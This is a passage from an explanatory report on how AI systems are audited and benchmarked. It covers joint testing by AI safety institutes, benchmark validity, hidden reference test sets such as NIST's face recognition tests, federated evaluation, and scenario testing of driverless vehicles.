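| First auditor: right | 173 | 3 |
| First auditor: wrong | 13 | 11 |

The auditors agree on 184 questions, so the whole gap comes from the other 16. If each of those 16 were equally likely to favour either auditor, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur only about 2% of the time. The same five-point gap is now good evidence that the auditors did something differently. They can look for the reason by reading the 16 pairs of answers. For example, the first auditor's software may have rejected "€1,200.00" because the answer key listed "1200".

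The comparison does not show which auditor is right, or whether the 200 questions suit the chatbot's users. If none of the questions concern self-employed people, both auditors will miss the same errors and still agree. A shared question set also becomes much less useful once developers have trained on it.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that auditors often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions. The formula above suits generalized accuracy, but its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in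 benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An auditor who ranks models should therefore state which accuracy the ranking uses.

### Three institutes test one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed NAAIMES, organised the test with the maths questions. In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

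Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had extracted the final answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of the reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so its first audit would have understated the model's performance by more than six points, and nobody could have detected the error from the score alone.

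The teams deliberately used different prompts on a reading test with some unanswerable questions. The F1 score combines how much of a model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Team | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed, optimised for this test | 82.7 |

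These differences came from the teams' methods, not from faults in their software. The American team measured what the model could do with a carefully prepared prompt, while the British team measured what it did with little help. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed one audit and failed two. The institutes discussed reporting the range of scores over several prompts and writing down the method before testing.

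Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

### Agents and automated graders

The network's third exercise, held in 2025, tested agents in two parts (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The first part tested whether agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and human annotators and two other language models judged whether the agents had behaved safely.

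Depending on the language, one of the judging models disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The effect on an audit depends on whether these disagreements cancel out. The humans passed one of the agents on about 46% of its tasks, so a judge that disagreed with them on 25% of the tasks could report a pass rate anywhere from 21% to 71%. In most languages, the judging models were more lenient than the humans, which would make an agent look safer, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter.

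Some of the disagreements were about what the agent had been asked to do. In one task, a user wanted money moved from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judging models classified the request as harmless. Other disagreements were about what counts as safe behaviour. When an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, but the judging models sometimes passed it because it had not finished the task.

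The human judgements are also an imperfect reference, because the annotators disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it. When a case was unclear, some annotators still chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked it as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on pass and fail criteria for each ambiguous task before the test.

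In the second part, teams from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two models 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered:

- The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, one model solved about 68% of the puzzles in InterCode but only about 11% of those in Cybench.
- Temperature mattered for one model. Its average score on InterCode fell by 39% when the teams raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. The other model hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited how random its answers could be.
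- Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect overall. A model without its Python tool could run Python from the command line instead, although it used far more computation.
- Repeated attempts often gave different results. One model solved 39 of the 79 InterCode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other model did so on 45.

Temperature can make systems harder to rank fairly, because a setting that is harmless for one model can put another at a disadvantage. But in a separate South Korean test on fraud and leaks, temperature made no significant difference to an agent's safety. Auditors should therefore vary a setting in a small trial before deciding how strictly to fix it.

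The tests also contained errors. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An auditor who corrected the name would have reported a higher score for the same model.

### Do two tests of "reasoning" measure the same thing?

Two auditors can make no mistakes and still disagree because they chose different benchmarks for the same property. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well language model benchmarks represent what they are supposed to measure. From 46,114 papers from leading conferences, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the benchmarks' definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

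About 78% of the papers defined the property they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. If one auditor counts a refusal to discuss medication as harmless and another counts it as a failure to help, adding test questions will not make their results agree. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not tell whether one model's small lead was due to chance.

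The choice of tasks can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a maths exam that students take without calculators. Its questions keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers. An auditor who tested the tax chatbot with such questions could overrate its ability to fill in a real tax return.

The review itself illustrates how hard it is to get consistent judgements. Two specialists used the same questionnaire to review each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, this would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Auditors who aren't specialists, or who work from a broadly worded criteria catalogue, may well agree less often.

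*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Benchmarks for the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a maths benchmark follow their reading scores more closely than their scores on other maths benchmarks, the benchmark may be measuring reading. These checks need results from many models, which a single audit cannot provide.

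### How laboratories check one another

Medical and industrial laboratories have the same problem and have developed three main ways to deal with it.

A reference material is a sample with a known value, such as blood serum with a certified amount of cholesterol. A laboratory measures it like any other sample and checks whether its result matches the certified value.

Traceability links a measurement to a common unit through a chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty. For example, a technician checks a shop's scale against a set of weights that a laboratory has checked against more accurate ones, and so on up to the kilogram. Each country has a national metrology institute that maintains its measurement standards, such as the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain.

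In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. The standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for these organisers. A common score is z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X the accepted value and σ the spread that the organiser tolerates. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, while one below −3 or above 3 requires action. If the organiser of the 2024 maths test had used 96% as the accepted value and tolerated a spread of one percentage point, Singapore's first result would have had a z of about −6. This would have alerted the institute to a problem before it published anything.

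AI has only rough equivalents of the tools used in metrology, the science of measurement, such as reference materials and traceability. Public benchmarks serve as reference materials, but usually without a certified value for any model. Tobias Schäffter of PTB, Germany's metrology institute, has called for high-quality data sets and standardised metrics (BIPM, 2024). Traceability is the least developed, because fairness and reasoning have no unit like the kilogram. An error rate needs no unit, but auditors must still agree on what counts as an error. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation as a whole makes very little use of metrology.

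The joint exercises come closest to proficiency tests, but the participants worked out the method as they went along, and nobody scored them or set a limit they had to meet. There seems to be no regular scheme under ISO/IEC 17043 for organisations that audit AI systems.

Such a scheme would be easier to run for AI in one respect, because an organiser can send every auditor an exact copy of a model, whereas blood serum spoils and can vary between bottles. The organiser could also plant known faults in the model, such as a higher error rate for one age group, and count how many auditors find them. The scheme would work less well for models that auditors can reach only through a company's website, because the company may change them during the test.

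### What NIST and NPL propose

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a voluntary draft guide in January 2026, with steps for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The statistical report that followed in February recommends a model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each system's ability. This can reduce uncertainty without adding test questions, but the auditor has to check the extra assumptions it relies on. NIST also announced a voluntary programme to test models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

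Under the NAAIMES guidance, which builds on NIST's draft, evaluators should record the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the settings and the grading method, and keep the full logs. A second auditor could use these records to repeat the test or find out why the results differ. If a language model does the grading, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its grades with human grades.

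NAAIMES also advises evaluators to improve their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. This prevents evaluators from fitting a prompt to the questions that count, but it makes small tests less precise. An auditor with 200 questions would reserve about 50, and at 90% accuracy the standard error would double from 2.1 to 4.2 points. The guidance doesn't cover deliberate attacks on a model or how to interpret results, and it leaves problems specific to agents to other documents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

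The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) scheduled the launch of its Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November 2026. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL promises more repeatable and comparable methods, including ways to define what an evaluator is measuring and how uncertain the result is. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a £10.5 million contract (before tax) for the centre from April 2026 to March 2030. It is too early to judge the centre by its results.

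### How uniform should tests be?

If every auditor must use the same test, the results are easy to compare, but the test may miss the risks of a particular use. Suppose two tax chatbots both score 92% on a standard set of questions in textbook English, but one fails badly when seasonal workers describe their jobs in broken English. A farm that employs such workers needs to know this, but can't learn it from the standard score.

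*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report by metrologists at NPL, argues that evaluation should fit the system's purpose and setting. It notes that agreed metrics exist for much of a model's performance, but that properties such as explainability depend strongly on the user. One clinician may accept an explanation that another rejects. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* also calls for assurance that depends on context, and for measuring real-world effects as well as models. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for organisations to build their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests".

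Identical prompts can also be unfair to some systems. NAAIMES points out that when a prompt works badly with a model, the result shows little about what the model can do. It recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way, but let the purpose of the test determine how far they standardise prompts and settings. A buyer who will use the chatbot as delivered needs results with the delivered settings. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help a criminal has to look for the prompt that produces the most capable answers.

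The objection is strongest for the choice of test cases. It hardly applies to records, uncertainty estimates or the definition of an error, which auditors can standardise without hiding anything. Auditors could test every tax chatbot on the same core set of cases and add a separate set for each use. They should report the two scores separately, because an average could hide a poor result on the second set.

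## Why are shared test data needed, and why are they hard to provide?

A common core of test cases makes audits comparable only if the developers have never seen those cases. Most developers test their systems on data they collected themselves, and an auditor who accepts those data also accepts the developer's mix of easy and hard cases. The table uses two invented skin-cancer apps to show how misleading this can be.

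| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on easy photographs | 95% | 97% |
| Right on hard photographs | 70% | 80% |
| Share of easy photographs in the maker's own test | 90% | 50% |
| Score in the maker's own test | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Score on a shared test with 70% easy photographs | 87.5% | 91.9% |

App B is better on both kinds of photograph, but the maker of app A can truthfully advertise the higher score.

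There may also be data leakage, or the developer may have dropped blurred photographs or kept adjusting the network until the score looked good. An auditor can search the records for signs of these problems but can rarely rule them out. If auditors collected their own photographs, their results would be independent of the developer but not comparable with one another. Catalogues for training data, such as BSI's QUAIDAL, do not provide shared test data.

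### How a reference test service works

A reference test service keeps one set of test data for everybody. For skin-cancer apps, it could work like this:

1. The service defines the task: which patients and cameras it covers, what answer the app must give, and how the service will score it.
2. It collects photographs, with legal permission, from clinics that did not supply the developers.
3. Several dermatologists label each photograph without seeing one another's answers. If the patient had a biopsy, its result settles the diagnosis.
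4. The service locks the photographs away and publishes a few examples so that developers know the format.
5. Developers submit their apps, and the service runs them on its own computers without an internet connection.
6. It publishes error rates with their uncertainty, both overall and by age, sex, skin tone and camera.
7. Each year it replaces some of the photographs and runs a few old apps on both sets. If they score three points lower on the new set, the new set is probably harder by about that much.

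Such a service only measures, so a regulator, buyer or certifier still has to set the pass mark.

### NIST's face recognition evaluations

The best-developed example is NIST's testing of face recognition software. NIST was already using sequestered data, meaning data withheld from developers, twenty years ago, according to its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006*. The photographs in its tests of demographic effects came from US police bookings, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings, Biometric Update reports. The main set in 2018 contained 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, according to *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018).

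Developers anywhere in the world can take part free of charge. To enter the video test, they send the algorithm, a participation agreement and an encryption key through an online form, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*. NIST runs each algorithm as a black box, without examining how it works inside. Some tests compare two photographs, as at the entrance gate, and others search for one face in a large collection. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an edition from March 2026 covered more than 350 algorithms for comparing two photographs.

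In 2019, NIST found that with good portraits, the best face recognition programs failed to rank the right person first in only about one in 1,000 searches of a collection of 12 million people. But for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score so weak that a human had to decide whether the match was real. The first figure alone would therefore have misled a buyer who wanted to use the software without human review.

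NIST also reports results by subgroup. To measure false matches, it compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using 50 groups (two sexes, five age groups and five regions). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates across these groups, with the similarity threshold fixed so that the overall rate is 0.00003, or about one in 33,000.

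These differences can be large. *Face Recognition* (Grother, NIST, 2026) reports that, among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs born in Poland but one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, about fifteen times as many. The owner of an entrance gate who knew only the overall false match rate would not expect this. False matches can occur even with perfect photographs, and one possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Failures to recognise the same person depend more on the photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera set too low for tall people, so the two problems need different fixes.

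Grother says the tests are not a certification, and NIST sets no pass mark. The results apply only to the algorithm, not to a whole gate with its camera, lighting and guard. Grother warns that algorithms can produce false matches on very low-resolution pictures, so an owner with poor cameras still needs a local test.

### What became of the ITU and WHO platform?

In July 2018, ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a focus group to do something similar for medical AI. Under the plan presented in Wenzel (2019), a group of specialists for each medical task would collect undisclosed test data and agree on the inputs, outputs and scoring method. According to ITU, the data had to come from various hospitals, people and measuring devices to show whether a program worked outside the place where its makers had developed it. Developers would submit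 trained models, which would process the hidden cases one at a time on the focus group's computers. Berghoff and colleagues explain that the benchmark would come before the clinical evaluation and was not meant to replace it.

The group presented a first trial benchmarking run in Geneva in mid-2019, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *First proof-of-concept benchmarking run presented in ITU/WHO Focus Group* (2019). Volunteers then worked on six software packages for acquiring, storing and labelling data, running models, evaluating them and reporting the results. ITU's *FG-AI4H Open Code Initiative (OCI)* describes the planned platform as a neutral arbiter between companies that do not want to share their data or models.

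Nine of the 24 specialist groups, including those for skin disease, malaria and snakebite, took part in trial audits on the platform. The audits served mainly to train the groups and publish methods. The groups also had to describe their data more carefully, which is useful but does not rank products.

The focus group had expected to finish in 2020 but closed in September 2023. It left 36 guidance documents and a platform that ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health* describes as a proof of concept. The same final report calls the work "far from complete" and says the group had not dealt with large language models.

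A successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, took over the work and renamed the software project Open Code Infrastructure, but it has not turned the platform into a test service. At a meeting in Singapore, the initiative's evaluation group decided that it could not certify or evaluate specific tools and would give governments toolkits to do so themselves (Global Initiative on AI for Health, 2025). Its data group wanted data sets to stay on their original servers and put testing across hospitals last in its plan because that step needed the most resources.

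NIST had a permanent staff, a single well-defined task and millions of photographs that other agencies had already taken. The focus group relied on volunteers, had 24 medical fields to cover and had no data of its own. ITU acknowledges that two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, helped pay for the group's meetings and platform. The idea of hidden medical test data may therefore be sound even though this attempt did not produce a service.

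The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center in the United States releases most of its images for research and keeps about a fifth hidden for independent testing. It divides the images so that both parts have a similar mix of patients. This gives a fair test on new patients, but the hidden images come from the same hospitals as the public ones, so a program trained on the public part may do worse at other hospitals.

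The EU has concentrated on providing places to test AI products. Its four testing and experimentation facilities cover health, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. They started in 2023 with more than €220 million in EU and national money for five years. A small company can try a device in a partner hospital or a robot on a farm, and get advice on regulation. This may well improve the product, but each test serves one company. As of 2026, no EU facility seems to run all competing products of one kind on the same hidden data and publish the scores.

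### Keeping the test secret

Test items often end up in training data, a problem called contamination. A chatbot that can answer 80% of new questions will score 84% on a test if a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. In 2024, the data company Scale AI had people write more than a thousand new school maths questions in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored several points lower on the new questions, while the strongest lost little or nothing. Contamination can change how models rank as well as their scores.

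The remedy is to keep the test data secret, which is easier for face recognition than for chatbots. NIST's photographs stay on its own computers because developers send NIST their programs. Makers of the leading chatbots rarely hand over their models, so testers usually have to send their questions to the company's servers, where the company could store them. A contract can forbid this, but testers can hardly check whether the company complies. Using each set of questions only once is safer, but expensive when experts have to write them.

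A developer can overfit to a hidden test without seeing it, by submitting many versions and advertising the best result. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a developer submits 100 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error of each score is 0.95 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 92.4% on average, by luck. With three versions, the best will score about 90.8% on average. In practice, versions of one program make similar errors, so the gain is smaller.

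NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) allows a developer only one submission every four months in its main tests, which slows overfitting. The limit also delays testing of urgent repairs, and a determined company could get around it by submitting through a subsidiary. A service can add a second hidden test set that it uses only for final results, although this requires more data.

### Errors, gaps and ageing

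Test labels can be wrong, and these errors matter more as systems improve. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. If ten of the million pairs labelled "different people" really show the same person under two names, a good program will correctly match those ten as well. The test would then count eleven false matches, eleven times the true number. Grother reports that NIST's police photographs contain this kind of error.

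Correcting errors in test data can change which system design performs better, as well as the scores. NIST (2021) found that one of its test sets included side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. After the correction, every algorithm missed fewer people. Searching only recent photographs was also more accurate than searching everything on file for each person, which the earlier results had not shown. Anyone who had relied on those results might have set up their database the wrong way.

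A service can look for such errors by checking cases where several good systems give the same answer but the label differs. This misses errors that both the systems and the labellers make. A biopsy is better evidence than an opinion, but doctors usually biopsy only moles that look suspicious. The labels for harmless-looking moles therefore often depend on someone's judgement, unless the service waits to see what happens to the patients.

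Results for small groups are also unreliable. If 100 of 5,000 test photographs show dark skin and ten of those show melanomas, one more missed melanoma lowers the detection rate for that group from 90% to 80%. The service can collect extra photographs from the group and give them less weight in the overall score. But with 50 groups, as in NIST's tests, and 100 melanomas in each, it would need 5,000 melanomas, including many from groups in which the disease is rare. A medical service will usually have to report fewer groups and state that it knows little about the others.

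Test data also become outdated, because cameras, diseases and faces change. For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST added police photographs taken over 17 years to measure how recognition declines as a face ages. Testers can keep results comparable over time by running old systems on the new data, but only if the developers still allow it and the old software still works.

### Privacy, trade secrets and tests that travel

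Faces and medical records are sensitive personal data, and in Europe a test service needs a legal basis to collect them. It can remove names and dates of birth, but it can't blur the faces in a test of face recognition. Developers also worry that a rival could copy their models. NIST's black-box procedure gives them some protection, but it shows that a program fails without showing why.

In a federated evaluation, the organiser sends the model and a scoring program to each hospital, which runs them on its own patients' images and returns only the results. Suppose an app finds 180 of 200 melanomas at one hospital and 12 of 20 at another. The organiser can calculate that the app found 87% overall without seeing the images. The organiser should still publish the two results separately, since the app found only 60% at the second hospital.

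The Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge, which published its results in 2025, tried this on a large scale. Its organisers tested programs that outline brain tumours in scans at 32 institutions around the world. The programs did well on average but failed on particular kinds of data, and a test at a few leading hospitals could easily have missed those failures. In 2026, India launched BODH, a federated platform for testing health AI on real patient data, according to BIVDA's *Takeaways from the AI Impact Summit 2026*, a British diagnostics industry newsletter.

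Federated tests also have weaknesses. Hospitals may label the same tumour differently, and the organiser can't look at the images to find out whether the program or the label is wrong. Each hospital also needs staff and suitable computers to run the test. Results for very small groups can still reveal something about a patient, so hospitals may have to withhold the subgroup figures that an auditor wants.

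Another option is to use protected hardware. Some processors can keep a program and its data encrypted in memory, which is meant to prevent even the computer's owner from reading them. The processor first issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The hospital and the developer release the keys to the images and the model only after checking this statement. The program then outputs only the agreed scores.

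This protection depends on who has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers in the United States described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. With such keys, an attacker could forge the signed statements. A developer who hosted the test on its own server could, in principle, use such an attack to read the hidden questions. The server should therefore be on the premises of a third party that both sides trust, so the hardware only partly removes the need for such a party.

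A third technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. It needs no trusted processor but is still very slow for large models. According to ITU, the focus group's software team worked on it with the company Inpher.

| Arrangement | Where the test data go | Where the system goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central service, as at NIST | They stay with the service | To the service | The developer must trust the service |
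| Test over the internet | To the developer's servers | It stays with the developer | The developer can keep the questions |
| Federated evaluation | They stay with each hospital | To every hospital | Labels may differ, and nobody can inspect all the data |
| Protected hardware | Encrypted, into a shared machine | Encrypted, into the same machine | Someone with access to the machine may break in |

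For medical images, a federated test with a small central set would probably work best. The central set would let the organiser check that the hospitals apply the same labelling rules. For a chatbot whose maker will not release it, protected hardware at a neutral site looks more promising than a contract.

### Incidents as a source of test cases

Even a large random sample may contain none of the rare cases that do the most harm. Incident reports can help find them. Suppose a patient reports that an app classified her melanoma as harmless from a photograph taken under a yellow bathroom lamp. The service can collect many photographs of other moles under yellow light, with confirmed diagnoses, and add them to the hidden set. Testing every app on her photograph alone would show little, because developers could add it to their training data once the incident became public.

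Public collections of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database, depend heavily on news reports. Journalists are more likely to hear about a car crash than about a wrongly rejected loan, and many reports omit the software version or exact input needed to reproduce the failure. Companies have better records but fear that sharing them would bring lawsuits and bad publicity. A trusted body could accept confidential reports, remove names and pass on only the conditions that caused the failure. Companies would still have to notice the failure first, and a missed melanoma may come to light only years later.

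Incident cases also need a separate score. They show whether developers have fixed known faults, but nobody knows how many successful uses there were for each reported failure, so the frequency of incidents in a database cannot be used to estimate the error rate. Developers of automated cars have the same problem when they add accidents to the scenario databases they use for testing.

### Who should own and pay for the data?

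Labelling is only part of the cost. If three dermatologists each spend a minute on each of 10,000 photographs, that takes 500 hours, which a large company could easily afford. Collecting the photographs, obtaining permission, following up patients, guarding the data and replacing them every few years cost much more. Computing capacity can also limit testing. In 2021, NIST suspended one type of face recognition test for computational reasons.

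The case for public provision is that everyone benefits from comparable results, including buyers who would never pay for a test. A public body can test small developers' systems for free and publish bad results without losing a customer. It may also have access to data that no company could lawfully collect. But a government that supplies the photographs may also buy the software, and its own needs will influence what gets tested. NIST's photographs, for example, are better suited to testing software for border control and policing than for recognising pupils in a school canteen.

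Relying on a single public service also creates a single point of failure. In August 2025, NIST paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). New face recognition results had appeared by January 2026, but developers had no equivalent service to use in the meantime.

Private companies can often build a test faster and pay specialists better. They can keep up with new products, such as agents, without waiting for a government budget. However, a company that sells training data to developers, or depends on their fees, has a reason to please them. It may also refuse to let outsiders check its labels, since the data are its main asset.

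Public money is most justified for uses where mistakes can seriously hurt people who did not choose the system, such as medical diagnosis and policing. A public body could own the rules, the core test set and the right to publish, and pay several private laboratories to collect data and run the tests. Hospitals could keep their patients' images and receive a fee for each federated test. Developers could pay part of the running costs, as long as the fee is the same whether they pass or fail. From the start, the budget would have to include money to replace part of the hidden test set each year, because the set otherwise loses value.

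## What do scenario databases and simulations add?

A hidden test set measures how often a system fails on the kinds of cases it contains. The worst failures of driverless vehicles are so rare that an ordinary test set would include hardly any of them. Engineers therefore describe dangerous situations, vary them systematically and simulate most of them. This can reveal faults that road tests would probably miss. It is harder to show that no serious faults remain, because that depends on which situations are chosen and how closely the simulator matches reality.

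### How many failure-free tests are enough?

If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p for which this probability is 5%. For small p, the bound is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A delivery van that has stopped for all 300 pedestrians in its tests could therefore still fail to stop for up to one in 100.

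*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

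That is the best case, since a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths if the fleet's rate equalled that of human drivers. Injuries are more common, so they are easier to study. By the same formula, about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

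The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A software update in the tenth year would break this assumption, and the engineers would need a separate argument for why the earlier miles still count.

Large fleets can collect miles much faster. For example, 5,000 robotaxis that each drive 150 miles a day would reach 275 million miles in about a year. But the public would have shared the road with them for that whole year, so these miles can confirm or refute an existing certificate but come too late to justify the first one.

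By the same reasoning, if a bicycle helmet passed twenty random drops, that would only rule out failure rates above about 14%. The helmet standard makes up for the small number of drops by requiring severe conditions, and scenario testing likewise concentrates on hard cases.

### Operating conditions and scenarios

Scenario testing starts with the operational design domain, the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. For a driverless delivery van, this might be a fixed route through a town at up to 60 km/h, in any weather except snow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets the manufacturer set these limits. The vehicle must itself recognise conditions such as rain, fog and darkness, and stop safely when it reaches one of the manufacturer's limits.

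Naranjo, Aranjuelo and colleagues, in *Design and Implementation of a Data Model for AI Trustworthiness Assessment*, consider a driving system trustworthy only inside its operational design domain. A narrow domain leaves fewer situations to test, but testers must also check that the vehicle detects when it is about to leave that domain. For example, a van whose domain includes rain but not snow would keep driving in untested conditions if it mistook snow for rain.

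The next step is to list what could happen within the domain. The European Commission distinguishes nominal scenarios, which are ordinary traffic; critical scenarios, such as low sun that blinds a camera; and failure scenarios, in which part of the vehicle breaks. Manufacturers can find scenarios in recorded traffic or have experts work out what might go wrong. They need both methods, because recordings contain only what has already happened and experts can overlook everyday events.

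Engineers then describe each scenario at three levels of detail:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A pedestrian walks out from behind a parked car into the van's path |
| Logical | Parameters and their ranges | Van at 20–60 km/h; pedestrian at 2–5 km/h, first visible 10–50 m ahead; day, dusk or night; dry or wet road |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Van at 50 km/h; pedestrian at 5 km/h, first visible 25 m ahead; night; wet road |

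People can discuss a scenario at the functional level without technical knowledge, but only a concrete scenario can be run on a computer or a test track.

### A pedestrian steps out

A simple calculation gives a first idea of which concrete scenarios are dangerous. The van's stopping distance is

d = v × (ρ + τ/2) + v² / (2β),

where v is its speed, ρ the time before it starts to brake, τ the time the brakes need to reach full force, and β the deceleration. For vehicles whose passengers, if any, wear seat belts, the EU rules assume 0.1 seconds, 0.3 seconds and 6 m/s². At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the van needs about 19.5 metres. It would stop in time for a pedestrian who appears 25 metres ahead.

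Suppose the van can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road. It needs about 27.6 metres to stop and, if the pedestrian is still in its path, hits them at about 16 km/h. When something hides a crossing pedestrian from view, the EU rules for town and country roads require the vehicle to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The van slows by 34 km/h, so it meets this requirement even though it hits the pedestrian.

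A careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the parked car. At 40 km/h, the van would need only about 18 metres to stop on the wet road and would not hit anyone. The EU rules also require vehicles to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but a simulation that starts when the pedestrian appears cannot test this. The starting point of a scenario can therefore determine which faults it reveals.

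The calculation also assumes that the van recognises the pedestrian immediately. To test this, the simulator has to generate the data that the cameras and other sensors would record and pass it to the driving software. In a closed-loop simulation, the simulated people and vehicles also react to the van. In an open-loop simulation, the software responds to a recorded scene that its actions can't change, so testers can check what it recognises but not how the encounter would end.

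Testers check a sample of the simulation results by repeating those cases on a track with a dummy pedestrian, and they also drive the van on public roads. The sample should include the cases that the van only just passed, because a small error in the simulator could reverse those results. It should also include randomly chosen cases, so that testers don't check only the results they already doubt.

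### How much has been covered?

Testers cannot try every speed and distance, so they choose a few values for each parameter. Five van speeds, four pedestrian speeds, five distances, three kinds of light and two road surfaces give 600 combinations. A simple coverage measure is the share of these combinations that the testers have tried.

If testers have tried 540 of the 600 combinations, coverage is 90%. But 100 of the combinations involve wet nights, and all 60 untested ones could be among them. Coverage of wet nights would then be only 40%. Testers should therefore report coverage separately for the conditions they consider most dangerous.

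Full coverage soon becomes impossible. Ten more parameters, such as the pedestrian's clothing and the slope of the road, with five values each, would bring the total to almost six billion combinations. Testers can reduce the work by requiring only that every pair of values appears together at least once. For the original 600 combinations, 25 well-chosen tests are enough. They would include every van speed with every distance, but could miss a fault that occurs only when the van is travelling at high speed, at night and on a wet road.

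The EU rules call for "sufficient test coverage" and mention minimum coverage thresholds, but don't give a figure. A figure alone would mean little, because a manufacturer could reach 100% by defining fewer parameters.

### Estimating rare failures from hard cases

Coverage does not show how often the van will fail in traffic, because a rare combination counts as much as a common one. Suppose one in 10,000 crossings is hard, with the pedestrian appearing late on a wet night. The van fails in 2% of the hard crossings and never in the others, so its overall failure rate is two in a million. If hard crossings were as rare in the simulation as in traffic, the testers would need about 50 million runs to see 100 failures.

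With importance sampling, they simulate hard cases more often than these occur in traffic and correct for this afterwards. The estimated failure rate is

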